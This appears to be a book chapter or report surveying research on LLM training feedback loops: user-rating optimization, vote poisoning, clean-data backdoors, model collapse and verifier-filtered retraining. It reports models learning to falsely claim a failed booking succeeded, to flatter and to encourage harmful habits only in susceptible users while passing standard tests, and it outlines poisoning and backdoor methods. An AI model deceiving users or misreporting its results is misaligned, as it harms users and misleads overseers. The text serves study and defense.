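In the shop's example, training leaves the hidden errors unchanged, but it can increase such errors if users reward them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users because repeatedly releasing a harmful model to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical.

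The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these with KTO, a method that needs only single rated answers, not the pairs DPO requires. The new model then held the next round of conversations.

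| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

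Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model rarely showed it in most of these settings. In the booking case, even a user who isn't gullible rates a false confirmation higher than an honest apology, because the user can't see that the booking tool has returned an error.

Most people may be unlikely to reward encouragement of a harmful habit, so the researchers repeated the therapy-style experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognize these users from their profiles and encouraged their habits, while giving the others appropriate advice. This earns the highest total reward, because bad advice to the 2% doesn't lower the ratings from the other 98%. The profiles of the susceptible users often described them as easily convinced, but the result held when the researchers removed that description.

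Harm confined to a small group of users is hard to find. Even if the model misbehaved in every conversation with the susceptible 2% of users, a random audit of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of those conversations. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Reading the model's written reasoning may not help much either, because in a version trained with 10% susceptible users, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user.

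Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into each round. This data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-style chats, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The second remedy was an LLM judge that removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the judge was best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the model trained on filtered data stopped claiming false success and instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, which the judge was less likely to flag as harmful. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the judge removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline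 ones.

Several parts of the setup are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and the risky choices turn out well for the users who make them. Companies also usually combine users' ratings with other rewards, which can limit harmful behavior, although those rewards didn't limit sycophancy enough in the GPT-4o incident. Other parts of the setup are common in real products. Assistants remember details about their users, users can't see every failed tool call, and companies retrain on ratings.

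Real ratings are also much rarer than simulated ones, which can give a small group more influence. Suppose 98% of users give a thumbs-up to one reply in 1,000, and the other 2%, who like flattery, give a thumbs-up to one in 10. The 2% then supply two-thirds of all thumbs-ups. Limiting how many ratings each user can contribute would reduce the imbalance. The experiment shows that targeting can happen, but it doesn't show how often, because nobody outside the companies knows how many real users would reward harmful advice.

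### Votes from an attacker

Some users may mislead the training on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker with an ordinary account, who can write prompts and vote on replies but can't edit them. The attacker gets the model to produce a chosen falsehood some of the time and upvotes it whenever it appears. If the company trains on everyone's votes, the falsehood can reach other users.

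The researchers simulated these votes and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of which came from the attacker. When the model had to choose between two statements about a made-up animal, it chose the attacker's version 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. The model still chose the false news 73% of the time when the researchers mixed 100 malicious examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so that test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

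The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as it would in a chat. The model rarely repeated the false facts at the usual dataset sizes. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, only 16% of the answers were false. With DPO instead of KTO, the effect was about 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Both figures are far below 65%, although Hillel and colleagues call the DPO results comparable to those with KTO.

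Insecure code is a more realistic worry. After training on 200 malicious examples, the model used a known unsafe setting in 60% of its open-ended solutions. The model could probably already produce the unsafe pattern, so training only had to make it more likely, which is easier than teaching a new fact.

Theory doesn't settle how many votes an attacker needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker may need to add many false preferences to mislead RLHF, but it also describes an attack that reverses only a few carefully chosen labels. The paper proposes a version of DPO that can tolerate a limited number of reversed labels, and notes a lack of defenses against attacks aimed at a particular result.

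A company can make the attack harder before training by limiting the votes it uses from one account, removing near-duplicate prompts, as Meta does, and discarding votes on replies whose wording the prompt dictated. These measures would probably stop a single careless attacker, but not someone with hundreds of accounts and varied prompts. Hillel and colleagues used open models and couldn't test the safeguards of commercial products.

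Adding good data may not be enough to protect a model from corrupted feedback. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), researchers repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own outputs while an attacker altered 20% of the preference labels. Mixing in a limited number of real images didn't prevent the damage.

### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

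Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make an attack more effective. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in response to prompts from a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered unrelated questions from Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. A behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, like this one, is called a backdoor.

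In the 5,000 lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together. Training can link the hidden preference for German to the task, which has no effect on ordinary questions. The clean lists contain the same task without the preference, so the name becomes the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for the fraction of the behavior that the model learns:

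L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

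The researchers found a smaller effect with harmful behavior. They trained a model on examples of reward hacking in which the prompt openly asked for it, a technique meant to keep the habit from spreading to other prompts. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned (harmful or hostile, for example), compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training data were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed at about 4.5%.

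A team can check a suspicious batch by training one model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without the batch, then testing both on prompts that resemble the batch. This is better than training a small model on the batch alone, which would have revealed little or nothing in these experiments. The team would then have added the batch to the kind of data that activates its effect.

Products usually have plenty of clean data for the same task, and data from one source often share a recognizable feature such as a template or a system prompt. But Clarke and colleagues made the poisoned data themselves and mostly used two small language models. Removing features that identify the source might prevent the effect, though they haven't tested this.

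### Retraining on a model's own text

A model can also get worse without an attacker if it learns from its own text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size to train the next version, and repeated the process. Later versions predicted real text less well and sometimes wrote nonsense, which the researchers call model collapse. The decline was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round.

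Rare cases disappear first. If a case has probability q and each new dataset contains M examples, the chance that none of them includes it is (1 − q)^M. Suppose one letter in 1,000 to the bicycle shop concerns a tricycle, and each model trains on 1,000 letters generated by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that the first dataset contains no tricycles, in which case later models can't relearn them from their own text. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate that the time until a model stops producing a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data.

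In most of these experiments, new text replaced the old. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding each round's text to everything collected before. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. The error on real test stories rose from round to round when new text replaced the old, but stayed the same or fell when the data accumulated. Extra data alone didn't explain the difference, because the error still rose, though more slowly, with larger datasets of entirely model-written text.

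Their analysis of a simple linear model shows why. Each round adds some random error. If the new data replace the old, every round's error counts in full, so the total squared error after n rounds is proportional to n. If the data accumulate, the newest batch in round i is 1/i of the dataset, and it adds squared error proportional to 1/i². The total is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. After 15 rounds, the total squared error is 15 times that of the first round with replacement and 1.58 times with accumulation.

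Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces. The error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. Results like these can count as collapse under one definition but not under another, as *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers use the term, points out.

Full replacement is unusual in real products. Airbnb trains on a mixture of old and new labels, and Meta pools the labels from all its rounds. Human judgments also add new information in each round, which Shumailov and colleagues' loop lacked. Keeping old data protects against random errors and forgotten cases, but not against a mistake that reviewers repeat every time. The bicycle shop, for example, would keep its outdated repair advice along with the rest of its old answers.

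### Outputs that pass a filter

Most flywheels train only on outputs that a person or a program has approved. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated retraining on outputs chosen according to a reward maximizes the expected reward. A company that retrains only on outputs its users accept is therefore optimizing for acceptance, even without a reward model, with the same risks as training directly on that signal. A filter can also remove every example of a correct refusal, as Shopify's success-only logs show.

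*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such a loop, in which a model estimates unknown quantities and a verifier accepts only outputs close to its own reference values. Over many rounds, the estimates converge to the verifier's values, whether or not these are correct. In a simplified example without random noise, the true value is 10, the verifier's value is 11, and the model starts at 7. If each round halves the distance to 11, the estimates are 7, 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. The model reaches the true value after two rounds and then moves past it. A team that stopped after two rounds would report a great success, but it could not have known from the verifier's results that this was the time to stop.

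The researchers also tested a generator of handwritten digits that started with only 500 real training images. In each of 40 rounds, it trained on the best 10% of its own images, as ranked by a verifier trained on 60,000 real ones. It reached a score of 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. The improvement came from the verifier's information about real digits, so a verifier with no more information than the generator can add little.

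In a similar 15-round test with news summaries, scores rose for several rounds and then leveled off. The filter compared each summary with a human-written one. A product rarely has a correct answer for each new request, so its filter would be less reliable.

Gains can shrink even with reliable checking. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained on whichever of its own answers passed an automatic check. It improved in both rounds, but the second gain was about a quarter of the first on easier tasks and about half on harder ones. The gains shrank in all four independent training runs. Two rounds are too few to show where the gains would end, but the results don't support the idea that each round makes the next more productive.

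### Continuing from the last version or starting again

Whether an unwanted trait grows also depends on which model each round of training starts from. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or contempt for people, and then trained each new version on text from the previous one. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

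With ordinary fine-tuning, where each version started again from the original model, the trait usually stayed about the same or faded. In one set of 270 runs on free-form documents, it grew by 15 points or more in only 12, and growth usually made the text less coherent. Some models wrote almost nothing but emojis.

DPO, by contrast, amplified traits such as superstitious optimism under a wide range of settings when each version continued training from the last, while the answers stayed mostly coherent. The preference pairs always favored the latest model's answers over the original model's, so every round pushed in the same direction. When the researchers restarted from the original model each time, this growth almost disappeared.

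Meta restarts from Llama 3.1 for each version of its characters, which should limit this kind of growth. Cursor updates its model every few hours, which is probably closer to the continual setting, but its rewards come from developers, who won't always prefer the newest version. The least realistic part of the experiment is its assumption that users always do, since they may like some extra warmth and then tire of it. The datasets were also small, and each trait had only 12 test questions.

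Restarting costs more than continuing, and it doesn't remove bias from the labels. If users reward flattery in every round, a restarted model will learn to flatter again from the pooled data. Roe and colleagues recommend that companies track traits that raters tend to like but shouldn't reward, such as exaggerated positivity, from one version to the next.
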